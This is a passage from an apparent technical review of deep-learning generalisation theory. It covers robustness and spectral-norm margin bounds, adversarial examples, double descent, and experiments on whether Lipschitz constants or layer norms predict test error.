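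|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The proof compares each cell's share of the training examples with its true probability. The square root bounds the sum of these differences over all cells, and ε bounds how much the loss varies within a cell.

For a two-class classifier whose boundary stays at least γ from every training example, ε is 0 if no cell is wider than γ. The number of cells this requires grows exponentially with the dimension. For MNIST's 60,000 images and δ = 0.01, K can be at most about 430 if the square root is to be no more than 0.1. Each of the ten labels needs its own set of cells, so the image space can be divided into only about 43. That is enough to split the ranges of only five of the 784 pixels in half.

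Adversarial examples make this worse, since a cell that contains both an image and its adversarial version has ε = 1. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks misclassify some input within 0.031 of nearly every image. There would be about 32^3072, or 10^4624, cells of that width.

Xu and Mannor also proved that a much weaker kind of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation in the limit of many examples. This condition compares average losses over whole samples, so a network can satisfy it even if every image is close to one that the network misclassifies.

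### The argument against local generalisation

Before 2013, one explanation for the success of deep networks was that their layers let them generalise non-locally, to inputs far from any training example. For example, a network may recognise the same object photographed from two viewpoints, even though the photographs can be far apart in pixel space. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this explanation assumes local generalisation, meaning that the network gives the right answer for inputs very close to a training image. Their adversarial examples showed that networks often get such inputs wrong.

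The true labels are smooth, because a change too small to see does not alter what an image shows. Szegedy and colleagues accept this, but they found that the trained network is not smooth in the same way. Their result therefore counts against theories that assume a smooth network. It does not contradict the nearest-neighbour guarantee, which assumes smooth labels and concerns a different algorithm.

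It is also consistent with one kind of local generalisation. Random noise with a larger norm than the adversarial perturbations caused no errors on the two-layer digit network, so the network classified almost all points around its training images correctly, with errors in only a few directions.

A classifier can have low test error and still have adversarial examples, because test error is an average over likely inputs and an adversarial example is the worst input in a neighbourhood. Szegedy and colleagues saw an apparent contradiction between the two. Suppose the inputs have 784 coordinates, each an independent standard normal variable, so that a typical input has length 28. A classifier that is wrong whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.33 has an error rate of 1%, but half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of a wrong answer, and 99% lie within 4.65, a sixth of the typical length. By the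 isoperimetric inequality for normal variables, if the errors filled any other region containing 1% of the inputs, at least as many inputs would lie within a given distance of an error. For such inputs, low test error cannot prevent nearby errors unless it is extremely low.

Errors under random noise allow a similar calculation. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists one proposed explanation of adversarial examples as follows: networks make some errors on noisy images, so adversarial examples should be expected nearby. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 per pixel changes the answer in one out of a thousand tries, and the decision boundary is flat, the boundary is only 0.31 from the image.

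A classifier can also have a high test error and no adversarial examples. One that labels every digit a 7 misclassifies about 90% of them, and no perturbation changes its output. The heavily regularised linear classifier of 2013 was an intermediate case. Perturbations had to be more than twice as long to change its output as to change the two-layer network's, but it misclassified 20% of the test digits, compared with the network's 1.6%.

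### Rare but dense, like the rational numbers

To resolve the apparent contradiction, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable and yet dense, "much like the rational numbers". A set is dense if every interval or ball, however small, contains one of its members. Every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, but a number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero.

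Tanay and Griffin constructed a classifier that behaves this way. It is meant to separate positive from negative numbers, and it classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. Its test error is zero, yet every test input has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to it. They then asked why training would produce such a strange rule.

A network with continuous scores cannot compute a rule whose adversarial examples are dense. Suppose it classifies x correctly with margin M > 0. By continuity, a small enough change to x changes the margin by less than M, so the answer stays correct throughout some ball around x. That ball contains no adversarial examples. AlexNet's certified radius is tiny but above zero. Only inputs with a margin of exactly zero have wrong answers arbitrarily close by.

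Likewise, if the network gives a wrong class the highest score by a positive margin at some input, it also does so throughout a ball around that input. The set of adversarial inputs therefore has positive volume, whereas the fractions have total length zero. Density has no meaning for stored image files, because there are only finitely many of any given size.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 in the direction given by the gradient's sign and plotted the ten class scores against the step size. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and once the answer became wrong it stayed wrong over a wide range of steps. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. On adversarial examples that fooled both a maxout network and a linear classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Such agreement would be hard to explain if the errors occurred only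 at isolated, precisely placed points.

Later papers sometimes use the word "dense" in confusing ways. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) argues against the analogy with the rational numbers and says that adversarial examples form "dense regions", meaning solid regions rather than isolated points. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* wrongly describes the rational numbers as not dense.

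In a weaker version of the conjecture, which still stands, most images may have an adversarial example within some fixed distance h, even though such examples almost never occur naturally. The classifier with a 1% error rate has this property for h = 4.65, and all its errors lie on one side of a flat boundary.

### A bound built from layer norms

Since smoothness alone allows too many functions, a theory of networks needs another way to limit them. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, limited the weights. For n training examples, their theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every γ > 0 and every setting of the weights,

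test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + C · ||X|| · R · ln(W) / (γn) + C · √(ln(1/δ) / n).

C stands for constants and further logarithms, and W is the largest width of any layer. ||X|| is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all training inputs. If each has length about B, then ||X|| is B√n, and the middle term becomes, apart from C and ln(W),

B · R / (γ · √n).

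R is the spectral complexity. For a ReLU network whose layers have norms s_1, s_2, and so on,

R = (s_1 · s_2 ⋯) · ( Σ_i (b_i / s_i)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The first factor is the product bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the second, b_i measures how far layer i is from a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as zero or the identity. It is the sum, over the layer's neurons, of the distance between each neuron's incoming weights and the corresponding reference weights.

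The proof shows where both factors come from. It replaces the infinitely many possible networks with a finite list, chosen so that every possible network is close to a member of the list.

1. To approximate the output of layer i on the training data to within ε_i, the logarithm of the number of matrices needed is about b_i² · (size of the layer's input)² / ε_i².
2. The size of the layer's input is at most ||X|| times the norms of all earlier layers.
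3. The later layers multiply the error ε_i by at most the product of their norms.
4. Measured at the network's output, layer i therefore costs ||X||² · c_i² / e_i², where e_i is its share of the final error and c_i is b_i times the norms of all the other layers, or (s_1 · s_2 ⋯) · b_i / s_i.
5. Dividing a total error of ε among the layers as cheaply as possible gives a cost of ||X||² · (Σ c_i^(2/3))³ / ε². The square root of this cost contains R.

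The number of examples needed now grows like (B · R / γ)², with no power of the dimension. As with kernel methods, the improvement comes from excluding most Lipschitz functions, in this case those that no network with small weights can compute.

The bound has to use both R and γ. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that scaling up a network's weights inflates its margins, so a bound that used margins without norms could be made arbitrarily small for any network that fits its training data. The scaling cancels in the ratio R/γ, as it does in the certified radius.

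Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that the product of norms is unavoidable if that product is all we know about a ReLU network. The norm of the matrices' product could not replace it, because that norm is 0 for the network that computes |x|. The lower bound concerns all networks with a given product of norms, but training may reach only a small, better-behaved subset of them.

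*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) derives a similar bound by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the output changes. The bound contains the same product of norms divided by γ. In the paper's comparison, it is smaller in some cases than the bound in the preprint of Bartlett and colleagues, which used a larger b_i. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is never smaller than the bound in their final version.

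### How large the bounds are

A bound on an error rate says something only if it is below 1. With AlexNet's published layer norms, the product is 792,792. Take a margin of 10, images of length 194 (pixels averaging about 0.5 in size) and 1.2 million training examples. The product alone then contributes

194 × 792,792 / (10 × √1,200,000) ≈ 14,000.

With eight layers and zero reference matrices, the other factor of R is at least 8^(3/2), or 22.6, so the middle term exceeds 300,000 before any constants.

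The bound can be useless even for a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, such as an MNIST network with ten orthogonal layers of 1000 neurons. Each b_i is then 1000, so R is 10^(3/2) × 1000, or about 31,600. With digits of length 9, the middle term is about 1,160/γ. The network's margins cannot be much above 10, since its scores must change from one class to another over the distance between two digits. The bound would therefore still be over a hundred times too large to be informative.

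Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed several bounds for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The norm-based bound they used is a later one by Galanti and co-authors. *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) presents this line of work. If the norms stay fixed, the bound grows with the square root of depth, while a convolutional bound similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues grows at least as fast as depth to the power 3/2.

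| Quantity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Norm-based bound | 314,000,000% | 3.8 × 10^21 % |
| Bound from dividing the inputs into cells | 87% | 91% |
| Bound through a compressed second network | 3.5% | 35% |
| Bound through a second network trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17% |

The norm-based bounds are hundreds of millions of times the test error on MNIST and about 10^20 times the test error on CIFAR-10. Bazinet and colleagues attribute this to the usual training loss, which keeps falling as the weights grow. The cell-based bound is barely below 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

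The bounds in the last two rows do not use the network's smoothness. Bazinet and colleagues trained a second network with a good guarantee of its own, then counted how often the two networks disagree on images held out from training. For the network trained on a random subset, the guarantee comes from testing it on the remaining images. Such bounds certify that a network generalises without explaining why.

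Bounds based on other norms are also too loose. The path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to an output and sums the products, so it does not change when a factor is moved from one layer to the next. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) proves the sharpest known bound of this type for networks with pooling and skip connections. For ResNets trained on ImageNet, the path norm was 30 orders of magnitude too large for the bound to be informative. More training data may not tighten norm-based bounds either. In the experiments of *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020), the product of norms grew quickly with the size of the training set, which works against the division by √n.

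Bounds based on the number of parameters avoid the product, but they are large when a network has many more parameters than training examples. *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* gives the example of a ResNet50 with 23 million parameters trained on 50,000 MNIST images. A bound that grows like √(parameters / examples) is then about 21, again far above 1.

### Bounds that use smoothness near the data

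All these bounds depend partly on how the network behaves where no data occur, or in directions that the data never take. Several revised bounds are designed to depend only on its behaviour on the data.

The simplest way to improve Xu and Mannor's bound is to count only the cells that contain training examples. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) proves such a bound, which depends only logarithmically on the total number of cells, and reports that it is exponentially better than the original on common datasets. The bound is still informative only if examples share cells. If we form the cells by splitting each pixel's range in half, almost every MNIST digit probably has a cell to itself, making the bound vacuous.

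That repair does not affect ε, the change in loss within a cell. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) addresses ε by using the robustness of a single trained model in small areas around the data. It notes that a model can generalise well even if the algorithm that produced it is not robust. The cell-based bound in the table also applies to a single trained model, and its values of 87% and 91% leave much room for improvement.

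For norm-based bounds, the obvious target is the worst-case stretching of each layer. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether an average measured on the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constants of the nonlinear functions. In 2018, Arora and co-authors used average behaviour in a different way, through compression. Rounding a layer's weights disturbs its output roughly like random noise, and later layers usually stretch random noise much less than their norms allow. One can therefore round coarsely or remove many parameters without changing the scores by more than γ. If q parameters with r possible values each are left, the compressed network satisfies

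test error ≤ (share of training examples on which the original has margin at most γ) + C · √(q · ln(r) / n).

This bound applies to the compressed network, not the original. Guha, Dubey and Huo (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for MBP via Sparse Matrix Sketching*, applied it to networks after removing the smallest weights. On CIFAR-10, their bound was at least 10 million times smaller than three standard norm-based bounds, including Bartlett and colleagues'. But they assume that trained weights are normally distributed, and their limit on the change in the scores again contains the product of the layer norms.

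The choice of reference matrices can also reduce the norms' effect. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) uses the initial weights as the reference and accounts for weight sharing in convolutions. Its bound falls to about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, as the trained weights approach their initial values. A network gets little benefit if its weights have to move far from those values to learn the task.

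Smoothness along the data is the revised assumption that best fits adversarial examples. The tilted classifier in Tanay and Griffin's two-dimensional example has a Lipschitz constant of about 10, but its slope between two data points is about 1. The steep direction produces adversarial examples but does not affect the test error. A theory based only on slopes between likely images can therefore predict good generalisation for a network that is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

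Such a theory also replaces the number of pixels with the dimension of the data. The counting results of Hong and colleagues hold for curved surfaces as well as cubes, with the surface's own dimension as the exponent. This greatly reduces the count, but the exponent still has to be very small. For a ratio of 4, the grid count in d dimensions is 3^d. That is 59,049 in ten dimensions, close to the 60,000 images in MNIST's training set, and 3.5 billion in twenty.

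## Whether the Lipschitz constant tracks test error

A bound on the error rate can be millions of times too large and still rank networks correctly. If networks with larger Lipschitz constants reliably made more errors on new images, the constant would help to explain generalisation even though the bounds that contain it are far above 1. Luo and colleagues state in their survey that the generalisation gap (test error minus training error) grows with the Lipschitz constant. But the theory behind this uses the largest constant of any network in a family, and it gives only an upper bound on the gap. Of two trained networks, the one with the larger constant need not have the larger gap, so researchers have had to test the relationship by experiment. Their results depend on what they vary between networks, and on whether they measure slopes or multiply layer norms.

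### Slopes and test error as networks get wider

Khromov and Singh compute a lower and an upper bound on the constant. The lower bound is the largest norm of the network's matrix of derivatives over the training images. The upper bound is the product bound. They compute both for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, but only the lower bound for image transformers, whose attention layers have no finite constant.

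To isolate the effect of width, they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their number of channels. The table gives the largest local Lipschitz constant across the training images, from one run per width.

| Width | Parameters | Largest local constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,000 | 634 |
| 10 | 39,000 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,000 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,000 | 124 |
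| 40 | 609,000 | 106 |

The constant rises fivefold and then falls sevenfold. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit all its training data. For these networks the threshold should lie between widths 11 and 12, where the number of parameters passes 50,000, the number of training images.

Test loss often peaks at the same place. This pattern is called double descent because the loss falls, rises to the peak and then falls again. According to the usual explanation, a network at the threshold has only just enough parameters to fit the data, so it can do so in very few ways, and these may all be jagged. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one.

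Khromov and Singh tested this explanation on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs whose 100 classes they merged into 20. Across 16 widths, the largest slope, the average slope, the product bound and the test loss all rose up to the threshold and fell beyond it. They found similar curves on other datasets and with image transformers.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same pattern independently. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s of up to 64 widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the labels replaced at random. They left out batch normalisation and weight decay, which could have affected the slopes separately. They measured the root mean square of the local constants at the training images, which is less sensitive to a few steep places than a maximum is. It peaked together with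 the test error, at width 14 for the convolutional networks and width 5 for the ResNets on CIFAR-10. The peak also appeared when they measured slopes at test images and at random noise far from any photograph.

The two curves move in opposite directions among the narrowest networks. As width increases, the test error falls at first, because a slightly larger network can learn more of the task, while the slopes are already rising. In the table, the narrowest network has a smaller constant than the one with 15 times as many parameters, but it is too small to fit its training data.

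One weakness of Khromov and Singh's comparison is that it uses the test loss, which can rise with the scale of the scores even if no answer changes. The Lipschitz constant also rises with that scale, so part of the agreement between slope and test loss could come from networks near the threshold having larger scores. Gamba and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing slopes with the share of wrong answers, which doesn't change with the scale.

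### Two proposed links between slope and error

Khromov and Singh suggest that steep networks generalise badly because they are more sensitive to the randomness of training. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights give different outputs for a new image, and the variance of these outputs adds to the average squared error.

A small constant limits this variance. The fully connected networks in this experiment have no biases, so they all output zero for an input of zeros. A network with constant C therefore cannot output a vector longer than C · ||x|| for an input x, and the variance between such networks is at most C² · ||x||². Khromov and Singh prove a more general bound and find that it rises and falls with width roughly as the true variance does. The rest of the error, which comes from the average network being wrong, hardly changed with width. However, the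 bound was well above the true variance, and networks with large constants can still agree with each other.

Gamba and colleagues connect the slope to the curvature of the training loss, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. The connection starts in the first layer, which multiplies the input x by a matrix W. Raising every entry of x by 1% has the same effect on Wx as raising every weight in W by 1%. A network that is sensitive to its input must therefore also be sensitive to its weights.

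In symbols, let g be the gradient of a score with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg, whose length is at most ||W|| · ||g||. The gradient with respect to the weights in W consists of all the products g_i x_j, and its length is ||g|| · ||x||. Hence

slope in the input ≤ (||W|| / ||x||) · slope in the weights.

Near a minimum, the curvature of the loss limits its slope with respect to the weights. For a bowl-shaped loss ½hw², which has curvature h, the slope is hw, and its square is 2h times the loss. Gamba and colleagues combine these two steps to show that, for networks trained with squared error, the average squared slope of the loss with respect to the input is at most a multiple of the curvature times the largest loss on any training image. In their experiments the curvature also peaked near the interpolation threshold.

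This theorem concerns the slope of the loss, which can be small even where the scores are steep. With squared error, the gradient of the loss is the network's error multiplied by the gradient of its score. If the network fits an image perfectly, the slope of the loss at that image is zero, however steep the score is. The theorem therefore only partly explains why curvature and score slope peak together in experiments.

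### Both quantities change during training

Networks get steeper as they train. In a fully connected network with 256 hidden neurons, trained on the simplified digits of MNIST1D, Khromov and Singh found that the largest slope, a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, grew 63-fold and the product bound, an upper bound, grew 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons, the factors were 40 and 10. They describe the two bounds as drifting rapidly apart, but these factors imply that the ratio of the upper bound to the lower hardly changed in the narrower network and fell to a quarter of its initial value in the wider one.

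The gap between the bounds widens during training in deep networks. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the fitted growth rates imply that the largest slope rose by about 20% between epochs 60 and 90 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the product bound rose about 19-fold.

The constant grows partly because cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as the scores increase, even after every training image is classified correctly. But the constant also grew under squared error, which has a fixed target for each score. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) models training as a random process and derives that the upper bound grows without limit near convergence. Step size also matters, because the weights can move no further than the sum of the training steps. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints*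 (2025) proves that networks stay smooth if the learning rate eventually decays. In its experiments, small networks trained at a constant rate were about as smooth as those trained at a decaying rate.

Test error usually falls early in training, when the slopes are growing fastest. Gamba and colleagues observed this at every width. Later, test error rose in networks near the threshold, while in wide networks it rose and then fell again. The slopes kept increasing throughout. Within a single network, the relationship between slope and test error could therefore be negative, positive or mixed, depending on the stretch of training.

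A neural ordinary differential equation transforms its input continuously, at a rate given by a small learned network. *Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) recorded the product of that network's two layer norms and the generalisation gap after each epoch, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that larger products went with larger gaps. But both quantities tend to grow with training time, which could explain the correlation. The gap can also grow while the network improves. If the training error falls from 12% to 0% and the test error from 13% to 4%, the gap rises from 1 to 4 percentage points even though the network makes far fewer errors on new images.

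### Random labels

In 2017, Zhang and co-authors showed that large image networks can fit a training set perfectly even when its labels are random. The same networks generalise well when trained on correct labels. Network size therefore cannot explain generalisation, and an explanation needs some quantity that differs between a network trained on random labels and one trained on correct labels.

The Lipschitz constant might track test error, but it does not always increase with the share of random labels. Suppose each label is set to 1 or −1 by a coin flip. A network with enough parameters can fit all the labels by changing its output sharply between neighbouring inputs. A very small network can do no better than output roughly 0 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is near 0.

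Khromov and Singh predicted from this that the constant would rise with label noise as long as the network could fit the noise, and then fall. They tested the prediction by training convolutional networks of 15 widths on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 100% of the labels shuffled, in steps of 10%. The largest slope did rise and then fall, and the fall began at higher noise levels in wider networks. At every noise level, the largest slope peaked at an intermediate width. The widest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones, as one would expect from Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound, which shrinks as parameters are added.

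A network that fails to fit the noise has a small Lipschitz constant but a test error close to that of random guessing. The constant can therefore help distinguish memorising from learning only among networks that fit their training data.

### Comparisons across training methods

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues varied seven settings rather than width alone. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three choices for each setting, for 2,187 combinations. With repeats and a second dataset of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks. All of them had to reach about the same low training loss, because differences in training loss would otherwise have predicted much of the generalization gap.

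They then computed more than 40 measures for each network and scored how well each measure ranked the networks by generalisation gap. The score, Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 if the network with the larger value always has the larger gap, −1 if it always has the smaller gap, and about 0 if the measure and the gap are unrelated. In the table, every row but the last compares networks that differ in only one setting. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Sharpness here measures how small a change to the weights, relative to their size, can raise the training error above 10%.

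| Setting varied | Product of layer norms | Distance from initial weights | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.72 | −0.83 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | −0.72 | −0.72 | 0.76 |
| Depth | −0.91 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | −0.14 | −0.67 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.22 | −0.17 | 0.27 |
| All networks | −0.56 | −0.26 | 0.48 |

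The product of norms ranks networks by generalization gap worse than chance. Its score of −0.56 means that, of two networks, the one with the larger product had the smaller gap about 78% of the time. Dividing the product by the margin, as the bounds do, gave a score of −0.57. The path norm did better, at 0.37.

Depth has the strongest effect, and it is the easiest to explain. Deeper networks in this collection almost always generalised better, and each added layer with a norm above 1 makes the product larger. The number of parameters, which also increases with every added layer, got the same score of −0.91. Depth is not the only problem, though, because the product also failed in every other row.

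Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, repeated the exercise with new networks and a stricter criterion. They judged each measure by its worst case, because a measure can do well on average and still fail completely for some kinds of change. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks, with the networks in each pair differing in one setting. Every measure, including those based on sharpness, had at least one comparison in which it gave the wrong order for every random seed. The product of norms also did poorly on average, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues.

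They also found that many apparent differences in the gap were noise. Of 4,000 comparisons between widths, only 328 remained after they removed those in which the gap changed by less than random variation would produce.

### Adding training data

More training data usually lowers the test error, so a measure of generalisation should fall as the dataset grows. According to Dziugaite and colleagues, Nagarajan and Kolter found in 2019 that some of the best bounds then available grew with the training set, even though the networks made fewer errors on new data. In Dziugaite and colleagues' own experiments, most measures changed in the right direction with more data. The exceptions included products of another norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, which failed mainly in shallow and narrow networks.

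Such bounds divide by √n, where n is the number of training examples, but the product of the norms can grow about as fast as √n. Khromov and Singh trained a network with one hidden layer on 100 to 4,000 examples from MNIST1D. The product bound grew like n^0.53, or about sevenfold over this range, while √n grows 6.3-fold. A bound proportional to the product divided by √n would therefore not have improved with 40 times as much data, unless the margins had grown.

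The largest slope grew as n^0.37, or about fourfold. The maximum over a larger set of images tends to be larger even for an unchanged network, but the average slope grew almost as fast, so the function itself became steeper. The slope divided by √n falls as data are added, but the slope itself, like the product, rises while test error falls.

### How the conflicting results fit together

The results on dropout show most clearly that a network's layer norms can grow while its slopes near the data shrink. Jiang and colleagues found that more dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but increased the norms. When Khromov and Singh trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of dropout, the largest slope at the training images fell. The two experiments used different architectures, so this isn't a direct comparison.

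Other changes to training also moved the slopes in the direction their usual effect on test error would suggest. Stronger weight decay lowered the largest slope in the ResNet20. Training with the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent made a small fully connected network much steeper, and Khromov and Singh cite earlier findings that Adam's solutions generalise worse. Each of these comparisons covers only one architecture and dataset, far fewer than the tests of the product of norms covered.

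Measured slopes might also fail to track test error across networks of different depths. In Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks, the largest slope after training grew roughly as the square of the depth from two layers on, and the product bound grew roughly as the depth to the power 3.3. If deeper networks generalised better, as they did in the collection of Jiang and colleagues, ranking networks by slope would put them in the wrong order.

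The difference between slopes and norms cannot be the whole explanation, because the product of norms also followed double descent when only the width changed. The range of widths also matters. Gamba and colleagues' convolutional networks had between 510 and 1.6 million parameters, a range that crosses the threshold, where test error changes a lot. Jiang and colleagues used three widths, and nearly all of their networks could fit the training data. Beyond the threshold, width has little effect on the gap, which leaves little variation for any measure to predict.

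The distance from the initial weights behaves the same way. Gamba and colleagues found that in almost every layer it peaked at the threshold, as did the test error. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, where learning rates and dropout also varied, larger distances went with smaller generalisation gaps. A higher learning rate, for example, can move the weights further and still produce a network that generalises better.

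Sharpness, the measure that did best for Jiang and colleagues, is closely related to the curvature that Gamba and colleagues connected to slopes. This suggests that slopes near the data might have done better than norms in the large comparison. Jiang and colleagues did include one such slope, the norm of the input gradient, when they tested how much information each measure gives about the gap once two of the settings are known. It scored 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.042 for the product of norms and 0.054 for sharpness. But this test ignores the direction of the relationship, so the product of norms can score well by consistently falling as the gap grows.

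### What could be causing what

Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from experiments that vary only one or two settings, such as width, or that randomise labels. The setting may change both the measure and the generalisation gap without either affecting the other. This warning applies directly to the double-descent experiments. Suppose a network with barely enough parameters has to fit a mislabelled photograph of a cat. Fitting the wrong label forces the network to change its scores sharply around that photograph, which makes it steep, and may also cause it to misclassify new photographs of similar cats.

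The constant cannot cause errors by itself, since rescaling a trained network's scores changes the constant but leaves every answer the same. Dziugaite and colleagues make the same point about support vector machines. A bound on such a classifier's error based on the length of its weight vector may be accurate, but rescaling the vector doesn't change the error. The length is informative only because training on easily separated data produces a short vector. The slope could therefore be a cause only relative to the margin, and most of these comparisons used the slope alone.

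Changing the slope deliberately is a stronger test. Khromov and Singh trained a small network on MNIST1D with a loss that penalised the largest slope at the training images. The test loss improved, although the product bound hardly changed. In another experiment, they capped the layer norms of networks of many widths, and the peaks in both the constant and the test loss became smaller. One would expect these results if steepness contributes to poor generalisation. But a penalty on slopes also discourages large scores, which can lower the test loss without correcting any answers. Jiang and colleagues add that a penalty may alter training in other ways. They also argue that a penalty with no effect would prove little, because ordinary training may already limit the same quantity.

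Comparing images within one network gives little support for a direct link between the Lipschitz constant and test error. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, Khromov and Singh found that misclassified images more often had large local constants than correctly classified ones, but the correlation between the local constant and the loss across images was only 0.03.
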